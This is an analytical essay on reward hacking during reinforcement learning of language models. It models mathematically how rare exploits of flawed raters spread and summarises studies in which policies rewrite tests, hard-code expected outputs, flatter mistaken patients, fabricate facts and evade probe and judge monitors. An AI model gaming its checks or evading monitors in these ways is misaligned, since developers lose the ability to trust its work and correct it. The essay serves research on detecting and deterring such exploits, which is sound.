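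The same arithmetic gives different results for random and systematic errors. Suppose the rater accepts a family of falsehoods 10% of the time on average, the family starts at 1% of answers, and honest answers pass half the time. If the errors are random, *D* is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 and the falsehoods die out. If the rater instead always accepts one variant in ten and always rejects the others, the accepted variant starts at 0.1% of answers and has *D* = 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. It makes up half of all answers after about 1,013 units under plain policy gradient, or 13.8 under natural policy gradient.

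With more than two kinds of answer, rarity also affects which one grows first. Mei and colleagues consider three answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best answer starts with a probability of 5% and the second-best with 1%, training converges quickly on the best. If those two probabilities are swapped, the second-best answer's logit at first rises more than four times as fast as the best one's. The best answer still wins eventually in this idealised setting, but a training run may end long before that. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this a rich-get-richer effect, because what the model learns can depend on which strategies it explores first.

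### Exploits the policy never produces

The equations treat even a very rare answer as present in every update, in proportion to its share. Real training draws a finite number of answers, and direct reinforcement requires that the exploit be among them. If its probability stays at *p* over *N* independent samples, the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1−*p*)^*N*

If an exploit appears in one answer in 100,000 on average (*p* = 0.00001), it has about a 54% chance of occurring at least once in a run of 76,800 answers, the size of one run by Lyu and colleagues. An exploit ten times rarer would appear in about 7% of such runs, and one ten times more common in nearly all of them.

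The policy is rewarded for the exploit only if the rater also accepts it. If the rater accepts the one-in-100,000 exploit 40% of the time, a run has about a 26% chance of containing at least one rewarded instance. At an acceptance rate of 10%, the chance is about 7%. For exploits this rare, a stricter rater therefore keeps some runs free of any reward for the exploit. A single rewarded answer is also far fewer than the hundreds that came before exploitation in the runs by Lyu and colleagues.

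The protection weakens as the developer samples more answers. Sampling about 300,000 answers, as many as in four runs, gives a 95% chance that the exploit appears. The number of samples limits the search as an attacker's budget would in security, but the developer sets it according to how much training the intended task needs, so a longer run meant to improve the model's mathematics also makes finding an exploit more likely.

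Turner also notes that theorems guaranteeing a learner will find the best policy generally assume that it explores enough, but that a real agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. An exploit can therefore be worth any amount of reward without attracting a policy that never tries it. The developer can't count on this if the policy reasons about its rater, because its chance of trying a new exploit then depends on that reasoning.

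### The price of moving away from the start

The policy does pay one real price, the KL penalty, if the developer sets one. In Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs, the training objective is the reward minus a coefficient *b* times the KL divergence from the original model. Call the exploit's starting share *p*₀. Leaving out a constant, the objective for the two-answer case is

*pD* − *b* [ *p* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1−*p*) ln((1−*p*)/(1−*p*₀)) ]

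The first term is the extra reward from using the exploit a share *p* of the time. The bracket is the KL divergence. At the best value of *p*, a small further shift towards the exploit gains as much reward as it costs in penalty, so the derivative is zero:

ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) − ln(*p*₀/(1−*p*₀)) = *D*/*b*

The odds of the exploit at the optimum are therefore its starting odds times *e*^(*D*/*b*), and it makes up half of all answers once *D* reaches *b* × ln((1−*p*₀)/*p*₀). With *b* = 0.1, that threshold is 0.69 for an exploit that starts at 0.1% of answers and 0.92 for one that starts at 0.01%. If a pass is worth 1, *D* can't exceed 1, so at this *b* an exploit that starts below about one answer in 22,000 never reaches half at the optimum.

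With this penalty, making an exploit harder can have a lasting effect. If a rater becomes stricter and its acceptance rate for an exploit falls from 40% to 10%, on prompts where honest attempts pass 2% of the time, *D* falls from 0.38 to 0.08. Without a penalty, the exploit takes over in both cases, but takes about five times as long with the stricter rater. With *b* = 0.1 and a starting share of 1%, the exploit's share settles at about 31% with the lax rater and 2.2% with the strict one. Even with the strict rater, the exploit ends up more common than it was at the start, as it would for any positive *D*, but most answers stay honest.

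The KL penalty depends on how far the policy's distribution ends up from where it began. A policy that samples a thousand failed exploits and ends up with the same distribution incurs no penalty, whereas a burglar's effort grows with every door he tries. The penalty is also optional, and Lyu and colleagues trained without it.

Useful behaviour that starts out rare needs the same lead as an equally rare exploit. If the policy uses a sound but unusual method of proof in one answer out of a thousand, that method needs a lead of 0.69 over the usual approach to appear in half of the answers. A developer who doubles *b* to hold back an exploit raises the required lead to 1.38, which no method can reach if a pass is worth 1.

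A bonus for randomness rewards the policy for trying rare answers, exploits included, and so removes the protection that rarity gives under the KL penalty. Mei and colleagues analyse training that adds a reward for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over answers. They prove that this training approaches its own optimum much faster than plain policy gradient does. With two answers, a bonus of strength *b* and no KL penalty, the optimal odds of the exploit are *e*^(*D*/*b*), whatever its starting share.

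### What a real network changes

These idealised formulas all assume exact averages, fixed rewards, and a separate logit for each answer that training can change without affecting the others. A language model instead produces all its answers from one set of shared parameters, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of others.

An exploit that the policy has never sampled can still become more likely. If training reinforces confident wording in one subject, confident falsehoods in another may become more common before any rater has seen one. Turner gives the comparable case of an animal that already runs from wolves and, after a bear frightens it, may learn to run from large furry animals in general.

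The rule that the sign of *D* determines the outcome can also fail when answers share parameters. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives an example in which two shared parameters determine the probabilities of all the answers. From one starting point, policy gradient keeps the best answer less than about a twentieth as likely as a worse one, no matter how long training continues. So an exploit may never take over even if it earns a higher reward, and the honest answer may not return even after a developer fixes the rater to reward it more.

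Rewards on one kind of prompt can also affect what the policy does on another. Suppose an exploit passes 10% of the time, honest attempts pass 2% of the time on hard prompts and 80% on easy ones, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. If the policy can't tell them apart, the average *D* is 0.10 − 0.41 = −0.31, and the exploit should die out. If it can, it can learn to use the exploit on hard prompts, where *D* is +0.08, and answer honestly on easy ones. Getting better at telling prompts apart, which developers want for other reasons, could therefore help the exploit survive. *D* may also change during training, because the honest pass rate rises as the policy gets better at hard prompts, which may turn a positive *D* negative.

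Group normalisation changes the size of each update, because GRPO usually divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Lyu and colleagues show that in a group of eight with acceptance rate *q*, each accepted answer gets an advantage of √(7(1−*q*)/(8*q*)). This advantage is 2.47 when one of the eight answers is accepted and 0.35 when seven are.

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the reward. If a reward model scores an exploit at 6 and seven honest answers at 5, the exploit's normalised advantage is 2.47. If a better rater leads to a reward model that scores the exploit at only 5.1, the advantage is still 2.47. Narrowing the exploit's lead therefore has no effect on this update until the lead disappears. Accepting the exploit less often does still reduce the number of such updates.

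Normalisation can even favour an exploit that earns less on average. Suppose an exploit always gets 0.01 points for presentation, while honest attempts at a hard prompt earn 1 point 2% of the time and nothing otherwise, which averages twice as much. In a group of one exploit and seven honest attempts, there is an 87% chance that all the honest attempts fail, and the exploit then gets the full advantage of 2.47. In the remaining groups, its advantage is usually about −0.3. The average update therefore makes the exploit more likely even though *D* is negative. A developer who checks only whether honest answers earn more on average would miss this case.

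## Does a rare exploit get found during training?

According to the equations above, a rare exploit that increases reward eventually takes over, but late. A real run samples a limited number of answers and may end before that happens. Lyu and colleagues used real model judges to test which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit, and whether they could predict this before training began.

The experiment used 14 families of junk answers that earlier researchers had collected because model judges sometimes accept them. None contains any real mathematics. Before training, only 19 of 174,760 answers from the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, belonged to these families. Even if the judge had accepted all 19, a training step of 256 answers would have contained fewer than 0.03 rewarded exploits on average.

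Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities directly. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some with junk answers so that each exploit family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages, so each family appeared at each percentage once. Without the rotation, the exploits that a judge accepts most readily might also have been the ones the policy wrote most often, making the two effects hard to separate.

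Lyu and colleagues then calculated each family's exposure from its acceptance rate on 471 problems and its propensity in 4,000 sampled answers. For example, a family that made up 2.5% of the policy's answers and passed 69% of the time had an exposure of about 4.3 rewarded answers per step. They recorded these scores before training the policy for 300 steps.

Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, the three versions of the policy, and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. The original policy had solved each hard problem in one or two of eight attempts, and each easy one in five to seven. Nine more runs tested three other judges on hard problems, and three control runs started from a policy fine-tuned without junk. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 held-back problems twice. A family counted as exploited once the share of all answers that were wrong answers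 from that family and still passed had risen by at least five percentage points at two tests in a row.

### Which exploit came first

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs, so acceptance rate alone would have predicted the wrong exploit in the other six. It had the highest propensity in only two runs, and in five it was highest on neither measure.

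Of the two judges compared earlier, the one that was more accurate overall was more easily fooled by certain junk. It was also exploited more often in training, as the judges' exposures suggested. Starting from the same three policies on hard problems, policies learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

Junk had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would let through by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs with only two families each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure favoured one family while acceptance rate or propensity alone favoured the other. In four runs, the judge accepted the higher-exposure family less readily, but the policy wrote it 3.6 to 5.6 times as often. In the other two, the policy wrote it slightly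 less often, but the judge accepted it three times as often. The higher-exposure family took hold first in all six runs.

The 12 main runs with exploitation came from only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Each of the six extra runs had its own starting policy. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit for all nine policies, propensity alone for four, and acceptance rate alone for two. Acceptance rate was still useful for predicting whether a family would be exploited at all. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.937 and exposure scored 0.974. The judge's overall accuracy scored 0.379, so more accurate judges were, if anything, exploited more.

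### How long discovery takes

Exploits with higher exposure took hold sooner, at a step nearly inversely proportional to their exposure. The line Lyu and colleagues fitted to the first exploits puts the step at about 281 / exposure^1.03, which gives step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 68 for an exposure of 4. Each exploit had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers before it took hold. If an exploit needs a few hundred rewards to take hold, the one that collects them fastest will do so first, which would explain why exposure determines which exploit wins.

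No family with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, but this threshold would presumably be lower in a longer run. An exploit that collects 1.92 rewards per step collects 576 in 300 steps, which is well within the range that preceded the observed takeovers.

None of the three unseeded control runs had any exploitation, even though they used the most vulnerable judge. Lyu and colleagues also trained an unseeded policy against a judge that earlier research had found to be exploitable. The policy produced 5 junk answers in 76,800, and no exploit took hold.

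This result could mean that the policy is safe from these exploits or that it needs much longer to find them. If a single family had an exposure of 0.03, the fitted line predicts that it would take over after more than 10,000 steps, over thirty times the length of these runs. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates far beyond the data.

The study also covers just one small policy, one kind of task (mathematics with whole-number answers) and 14 known exploit families. Lyu and colleagues point out that larger policies may find exploits outside those families, and that seeding exploits doesn't reproduce how they arise spontaneously. The evidence that a higher dose makes exploitation more likely was borderline (p = 0.056). Across the four main judges, exploits took hold in none of 112 cases at the lowest dose, 2 at the middle dose and 7 at the highest.

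### Hard prompts

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, an exploit took hold in 7 of the hard runs and none of the easy ones. In some families, exploitation did not increase on easy problems even at exposures as high as 9.4, well above the level that was enough for an exploit to take hold on hard problems.

The difference comes from how often other answers are accepted. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An exploit that passes 60% of the time does much better than average on a hard problem, so the average update makes it more common. On an easy problem it does slightly worse than average, so the average update makes it less common. Each accepted exploit also got about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. Lyu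 and colleagues built a second score that multiplies propensity by the exploit's expected advantage, and it separated exploited from unexploited families better than exposure did (0.993 against 0.974). The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, which weakens the comparison.

Harder tasks may also make a policy more likely to attempt an exploit. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 finished models as agents with shell and file access, on tasks where they could cheat, for instance by copying answers from the grader's files. Each task had a harder version that required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts, and all 13 models cheated more often on the harder version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8% and 1.2% respectively, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 13.9% to 22.3%. The smallest of these increases could be chance, and none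 of the models was in training. If a policy in training behaves the same way, a developer who measures how often it attempts exploits on easy prompts will underestimate the rate on harder prompts, where a rewarded exploit has the largest effect.

The order of prompts also affects how early cheating begins. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 training runs in which models wrote code and could cheat on the tests. They counted cheating as having begun at the first step where at least half of the answers cheated. Training on easy problems first, a common way to help a model learn, led to earlier cheating than many other orders did. The paper suggests that this order leaves hard problems for late in the run, where correct answers are scarce and so compete little with cheating.

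### The starting rate is only part of it

Deng and colleagues also found that a policy that cheated more before training could take longer to reach onset than one that cheated less. The apparent conflict with the exposure study may arise because the two studies made different comparisons. Lyu and colleagues compared exploits within the same run, with the policy, judge and settings held fixed. Deng and colleagues compared policies and training recipes. Even with the same starting policy, changing the learning rate, the prompt order or the number of answers per prompt changed when onset occurred. More answers per prompt could make onset earlier, as expected if exposure matters.

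In one of their environments, a rare exploit also overtook a common one. The policy could see a few example tests. Many of its answers passed these by accident with flawed code, and a much smaller number had the expected outputs hard-coded. Hard-coding eventually dominated, probably because it works on almost any problem with visible tests, so rewarding it on one problem makes it more likely on others, whereas each flawed program is wrong in its own way.

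Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict the onset of an exploit. It estimates from a few small runs how a reward on one prompt changes behaviour on the rest. The simulator predicted the median onset step for new recipes with a relative error of 11.3%. Estimating the same median from five real runs of the recipe gave an error of 23.5%, because repeated runs vary so much. The simulator's forecasts cover only recipes that use the same pool of problems as the runs it learned from.

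Exploits can also spread by appearing in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model judge a known bias by adding half a point whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise or a particular format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two datasets with four biases each. In six of the eight settings the policy came to exploit the bias, starting between steps 68 and 478. They also measured, over the first 60 steps and before any exploitation, whether the feature appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. Exploitation began after step 450 where the feature was clearly more common in bad answers, and by about step 120 where it was about equally common in both. Training that rewards good answers also reinforces whatever features come with them, which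 would explain the earlier exploitation in the second group. With only six cases, this pattern is plausible but not established.

In the other two settings the policy never exploited the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare in those datasets and that the policy might have found them in a much longer run, but they did not test this.

### Exploits in the training data

A developer can accidentally make a model more likely to use an exploit. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. It is rewarded if the test passes, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test to always pass.

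Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. They then prepared the others with a common method, fine-tuning them on solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept all 15,599 solutions that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats that o4-mini had produced unprompted, apparently when it couldn't find an honest solution.

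After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, cheating peaked at 80% to 90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, but it stayed below 20% in two smaller models and near zero in Llama 3.1 8B. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the training, its cheating stayed near zero throughout. The reward and the weakness in the test file were the same in both runs, so the difference came from the starting policy.

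They also varied the share of cheats among the 2,000 examples used for each of three small models. Cheating began later with 5% cheats than with 10% or 20%. One model ended at a cheating rate of about 80% with all three shares, so a lower share only delayed the cheating. The other two ended at lower rates with 5% cheats, about 19% and 40%, compared with 45% to 52% with more cheats. It is unknown whether those two would have caught up in a longer run.

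The examples taught a particular way of cheating. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini sometimes had, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number. Cheating also carried over to other tasks. After one model was fine-tuned and trained with reinforcement learning on the puzzle, the share of its test-passing solutions that cheated on a standard set of programming problems rose from 4% to 41%. It cheated on these problems by hard-coding the expected outputs, which it had not needed to do in the puzzle. Training on one task can therefore make an exploit common on another task where it started out rare.

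The puzzle is small, and its cheats are obvious and take a single step. But Khalifa and colleagues note that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have documented the same kind of test tampering in training environments used for real products.

### Blocking the leading exploit

If exposure determines which exploit comes first, a developer might measure exposure and ban the exploit with the most. Lyu and colleagues simulated this in four runs, using a rule to reject every answer from one family while the judge graded everything else as before.

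In two of the four runs, they banned the exploit family with the highest acceptance rate, which had not won the original run, and the original winner won again. In the other two, they banned the original winner. The first exploit appeared later than before, by 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, and came from a different family. The bans removed the banned exploits, but the policy still ended up exploiting the judge in all four runs.

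The predictions recorded beforehand were right about the new winner in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the family with the highest remaining exposure did not grow because the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for the policy's answers in general. The family that won instead ranked third.

A delay of 10 or 20 steps is probably shorter than a developer would see in practice, because seeding had left 14 exploits in the policy at once and the second-ranked exploit was always close to the first. A policy with only one common exploit might take much longer to find another. The developer would have to run the same two-step audit again on whatever remains.

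An exploit too rare to win at the start can replace the winner later, provided the policy still produces it. In three of the six runs with two seeded families, the second family overtook the first before the run ended, even though its exposure had started between 0.89 and 1.46, below the level at which any family took hold in the main runs. In all six runs where a second exploit rose later, the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so only answers that the judge accepts more often can still gain. In one run the second family had disappeared from the policy's answers by then, and the first exploit stayed in place.

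### When the honest answer is the rare one

Honest behaviour, like an exploit, has to be sampled before training can reinforce it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted small grid games, built in 2017 to test AI safety, into text games that a language model can play. They trained policies of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the games with GRPO. In some games, a hidden score not used in training measures whether the policy did what the designers intended.

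In one game, a short path to the goal crosses a square that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The policies quickly settled on the short path. Çağatan and Zhao then added a prompt telling the model to consider unexplored areas and to question whether the obvious move was best. The policy explored more at first but still switched to the shortcut once it found it. Showing the model more of its own past moves didn't help. A small bonus for randomness changed nothing, and a larger one made the model's output incoherent.

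When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more reward than the safe route, so a policy that sampled both would still learn to prefer the shortcut. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the policy fails because it never samples the safe route, but in this game that can't be the whole explanation. In a second game, the designers wanted the agent to drive laps around a track but rewarded it for stepping on certain squares. The trained policies moved back and forth over one of these squares for a reward of about 22, while a much larger model that completed laps without any training on the game earned about 24. Even if training had found a policy that completed laps, that policy would have had only a slight advantage.

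A third game gives cleaner evidence because its reward matches what the designers want. The agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water, and it loses a point for each move. The smaller policies treated the water as the goal. Drowning quickly loses fewer points than wandering for a long time, so the drowned attempts scored above their group's average and training reinforced them. Reaching the goal would have scored far higher, but their training never converged on doing so. One run at 14 billion parameters learned to reach the goal and scored close to the maximum, though other runs of that size did not.

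The third game shows that training can miss an honest answer because it is rare, even when the rater scores it correctly. Fixing the rater is then not enough, since the honest answer also has to appear among the samples. Drawing more samples makes that more likely, but it also brings rare exploits into the training data sooner.

### Protection or delay

An exploit's exposure falls by the same amount whether the policy produces it half as often or the rater accepts it half as often, but the long-term effects can be very different.

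When the rater improves, the exposure of the persuasive falsehood from the first section falls from about 1.0 to 0.26. If the line Lyu and colleagues fitted held at these lower exposures, the falsehood would take hold at around step 275 with the old rater and step 1,150 with the new one. A developer who trained for 300 steps would see exploitation only with the old rater, and might think the better rater had solved the problem.

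The new rater protects against the falsehood if honest attempts pass more often than the falsehood does, because training then makes the falsehood rarer. If honest attempts pass less often, the new rater only delays it.

If an exploit beats an honest answer whenever it appears, its rarity only delays the policy from learning it, and the delay protects the developer only if it lasts longer than the training run. The unseeded runs suggest that the delay can be long, but it also depends on factors other than the rater. More samples per step, a few cheats in the fine-tuning data, or earlier training on a task with a similar weakness can each shorten it, and a longer run gives the policy more time to find the exploit.

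Many rare exploits are also riskier than one. Suppose a rater would accept any of a thousand different falsehoods, and each appears once in a million answers. A run of 76,800 answers would contain about 77 such falsehoods. No single falsehood would be rewarded often enough to dominate the model's answers, but together they would reinforce whatever they have in common, such as a confident tone.

A delay is still useful to a developer who is watching for exploitation and can stop in time. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four prompt orders that it predicted would postpone cheating. In real training, the onset of cheating came almost twice as late, on average, with these orders as with four standard ones. The policies were also slightly better at writing correct code before onset, a relative gain of about 4.7%. This approach leaves the loophole open and relies on the developer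 to end the run before the policy fully exploits it.

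## Can stricter rating make an exploit unprofitable?

A stricter rater can make an exploit unprofitable without catching every instance of it. If the exploit earns less reward on average than the honest answers it competes with, training makes it rarer, and longer training makes it rarer still. Economists use a similar comparison to explain why punishment deters some people from crime and not others.

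Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if it promises more than the same time and resources would bring in some other activity. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, that means

(1 − *c*) × *G* − *c* × *F* > *H*

where *c* is the chance of getting caught, *G* is the gain from escaping, *F* is the net loss from getting caught and *H* is the honest income.

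Suppose a fraud gains $10,000 if it succeeds, which happens seven times in ten, and loses $5,000 if the fraudster is caught. It is then worth $5,500 on average. Someone who could earn $4,000 honestly in the same time will commit it, and someone who could earn $6,000 won't, even though both face the same chance of being caught and the same penalty. Becker likewise expected people to offend less when legal income, the chance of conviction or the punishment rises.

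This condition has no term for search effort, so it can apply to a policy that searches without effort. The policy doesn't have to calculate anything, because the update rule makes the comparison. Honest ability takes the place of honest income, so a developer can make an exploit unprofitable by cutting its reward or by training the policy to do better without it.

### Three tasks with a loophole

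Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested how well detectors and penalties make an exploit unprofitable. They built three tasks in which a small open model, Qwen3-4B, learns to exploit the reward without seeding, and they ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

In the coding task, the policy writes programs for medium and hard LeetCode problems. A program earns 0.5 points for compiling and another 3.0 for passing its tests, but it can also pass without solving the problem by replacing the function that runs the tests. In the medical task, the policy answers patients who suggest their own diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. Matching a physician's answer earns 1.0 points, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5. In the biography task, the policy writes a paragraph about a famous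 person and earns points for the number of facts, the share of them that are true, and the quality of the writing. The number of facts counts double, which encourages the policy to make facts up.

Training used GRPO with 256 answers per step, for 400 steps on the first two tasks and 200 on the third. Wong and colleagues counted a coding run as hacked if exploits outnumbered correct answers or correct answers had almost disappeared. Without a detector, all ten coding runs were hacked.

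They then subtracted 3.0 points from every coding answer that a detector flagged. One detector was a probe that, like the lie detector described earlier, reads the policy's internal activations. It learned from examples of deception in other tasks. The other was a judge, the much larger model Qwen3 235B, which read each answer and scored it for signs of cheating. In most runs, the policy still cheated. Policies trained against the judge were only slightly better at honest coding than the untrained model, and those trained against the probe were slightly worse.

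For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the answers' true labels.

### The break-even point

For the 90% detector, Wong and colleagues give an expected reward of 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. A successful exploit earns 3.5 points but loses 3.0 of them nine times in ten, for an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8. When hacking began, the policy was solving about 35% of problems, so an honest attempt earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.55 on average. False alarms on one attempt in ten reduce this by 0.3, to 1.25. Wong and colleagues describe these false alarms as affecting correct attempts, but the figure of 1.25 requires them to affect failed attempts at the same rate.

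The same values give the accuracy at which hacking stops paying. If the detector is right a share *a* of the time on exploits and honest answers alike, and honest attempts succeed a share *s* of the time, the two payoffs are

exploit: 3.5 − 3*a*
honest attempt: 0.5 + 3*s* − 3(1 − *a*)

Hacking and honest attempts earn the same average reward when *a* = 1 − *s*/2, where *a* is the detector's accuracy and *s* is the policy's solve rate. To make hacking unprofitable, the detector has to be right more than 90% of the time at a solve rate of 20%, roughly where the policy started, and more than 82.5% of the time at 35%. A detector that is right 85% of the time therefore leaves hacking profitable at the start (an average reward of 0.95, against 0.65 for honest attempts) and makes it unprofitable once the policy solves 35% of problems (0.95 against 1.10), provided hacking hasn't become dominant by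 then.

Real detectors usually make the two kinds of error at different rates. Suppose a detector catches a share *d* of exploits and wrongly flags a share *f* of honest answers, and the penalty is *k* times the reward for passing. If an uncaught exploit always passes, it is unprofitable when

*k* × (*d* − *f*) > 1 − *s*

The left side is how much more the detector penalizes exploits than honest answers, and the right side is how often honest attempts fail. The table gives the break-even accuracy for a detector that errs equally often on exploits and honest answers.

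| Honest attempts that succeed | Penalty half the passing reward | Penalty equal to it | Penalty twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | impossible | 90% | 70% |
| 35% | impossible | 82.5% | 66% |
| 49% | impossible | 75.5% | 63% |

With the half-size penalty, even a perfect detector leaves the exploit profitable unless honest attempts succeed more than half the time. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that light penalties didn't reduce hacking at all. With the equal-size penalty, a caught exploit still earns 0.5 points, the same as an honest program that compiles but fails. The penalty only cancels the exploit's gain, so honest programming scores higher on average only if some honest attempts succeed.

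An exploit is unprofitable only if the policy can actually earn more by answering honestly. Wong and colleagues call agreeing with a mistaken patient suboptimal in the medical task, because a correct answer earns twice as much. That holds for a policy that knows the medicine, but Qwen3-4B initially answered only about 25% of the training questions correctly. If it agreed with every patient, and the grader always recognised the agreement, it would earn 1.0 on half of the prompts and 0.5 on the rest, an average of 0.75.

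### Errors that a policy can learn

A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. On test answers collected beforehand, the probe was 76% accurate and the judge 86%. Yet the simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat the probe and the judge at both suppressing hacking and preserving honest performance.

The comparison with the 90% detector is weak evidence, because that detector was more accurate than either real one. The 70% detector is a better test. It catches 70% of exploits and flags 30% of honest answers, so *d* − *f* is 0.40. The probe caught 51% and flagged about 10%, so its *d* − *f* was 0.41. The judge caught 67% and flagged 3.5%, so its *d* − *f* was 0.64. By the condition above, the judge should have clearly outperformed the 70% detector, but it did not.

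Wong and colleagues attribute the gap to systematic errors. A simulated detector makes only random errors, but a probe or judge also consistently misses certain exploits, so its catch rate falls as training shifts the policy towards them.

In three of the runs against the Qwen3 235B judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges that had no part in that training also lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the policy's answers. A developer who switched to a different judge might therefore find many of the same weaknesses. In the biography task, the probe caught 68% of invented biographies on its test set but only about 30% of those that appeared as the policy learned to hack.

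Evasion only partly explains why the real detectors failed. With an equal-size penalty and a solve rate of 35%, *d* − *f* has to exceed 0.65 to make hacking unprofitable, and neither real detector reached that even before training. Hacking would probably have been profitable against both even if their accuracy had never fallen.

A better judge helped, but accuracy measured before the policies were trained didn't show which judge was better. At that point, GLM 5.1 was right 85.2% of the time and Qwen3 235B 85.7%. Policies trained against GLM 5.1 then solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before scoring, which is roughly equivalent to giving human raters more time, made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training and GLM 5.1 less accurate.

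These experiments used one small model and loopholes that Wong and colleagues already knew how to label. Larger models may evade detectors in more sophisticated ways, and exploits in real training are more varied.

### How much random error training can absorb

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) studied random verifier errors in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs on 374 problems with three tests each, then evaluated it on 90 other problems with error-free tests. In the main experiment, the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and with a fixed probability the verifier reversed the test results for all 16, so that failing programs scored as passing and passing programs as failing. Whether the results were reversed was decided at random each time a prompt came up.

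A reversal negates each answer's advantage. If it happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − *p*)*A* − *pA* = (1 − 2*p*)*A*, where *A* is the correct advantage. As long as *p* is below one half, the average update points in the right direction, but it weakens as *p* increases. The scores below are averages from two checks late in training, where 1 means passing every test.

| Groups reversed | Share of the average signal left | Score |
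|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

Policies lost very little performance until about 30% of groups were reversed. The estimates are imprecise because each noise rate had only three to six runs. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the difference from clean training ranges from a loss of 2.9 percentage points to a gain of 1.8. Results were similar in a small check on multiple-choice science questions, where the best score was 0.603 at 30% noise and 0.600 without noise, from one run each.

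Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise, because each update is either entirely right or entirely backwards. When the verifier instead reversed its verdicts on 10% of answers individually, so that a single group could contain both right and wrong verdicts, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups. The 0.864 figure comes from only two runs.

Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots". All the noise in the table is random, so it doesn't favor one kind of wrong answer over another. If a verifier misjudges each answer with a probability of 20%, an exploit that is always wrong passes 20% of the time. An honest attempt that is right 35% of the time passes 41% of the time, so the exploit loses. In the coding task of Wong and colleagues, the tests pass every successful exploit, which is a systematic error.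 The detector has to undo that advantage, so a 10% error rate that hardly matters in Plesner's experiments is only just good enough at the start of Wong's.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with model judges, whose errors may not be random. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached a best score of 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early on and fell to 0.652 while the judge's own scores kept rising. That is worse than the policies did when 40% of groups were reversed at random. Both judges passed more than 90% of correct programs, so excessive strictness doesn't explain the decline. The smaller judge's approvals were less reliable, and exploitation would produce the same pattern of rising judge scores and falling real scores. With only one run per judge, Plesner and colleagues don't claim to have identified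 an exploit.

### Heavier penalties

If only the average mattered, a developer could compensate for a weak detector by raising the penalty, since doubling *k* halves the required *d* − *f* and takes no extra work. Becker noted a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction deters human offenders more than the size of the punishment does. Penalties in training have a different drawback, because they also reward the policy for avoiding the detector.

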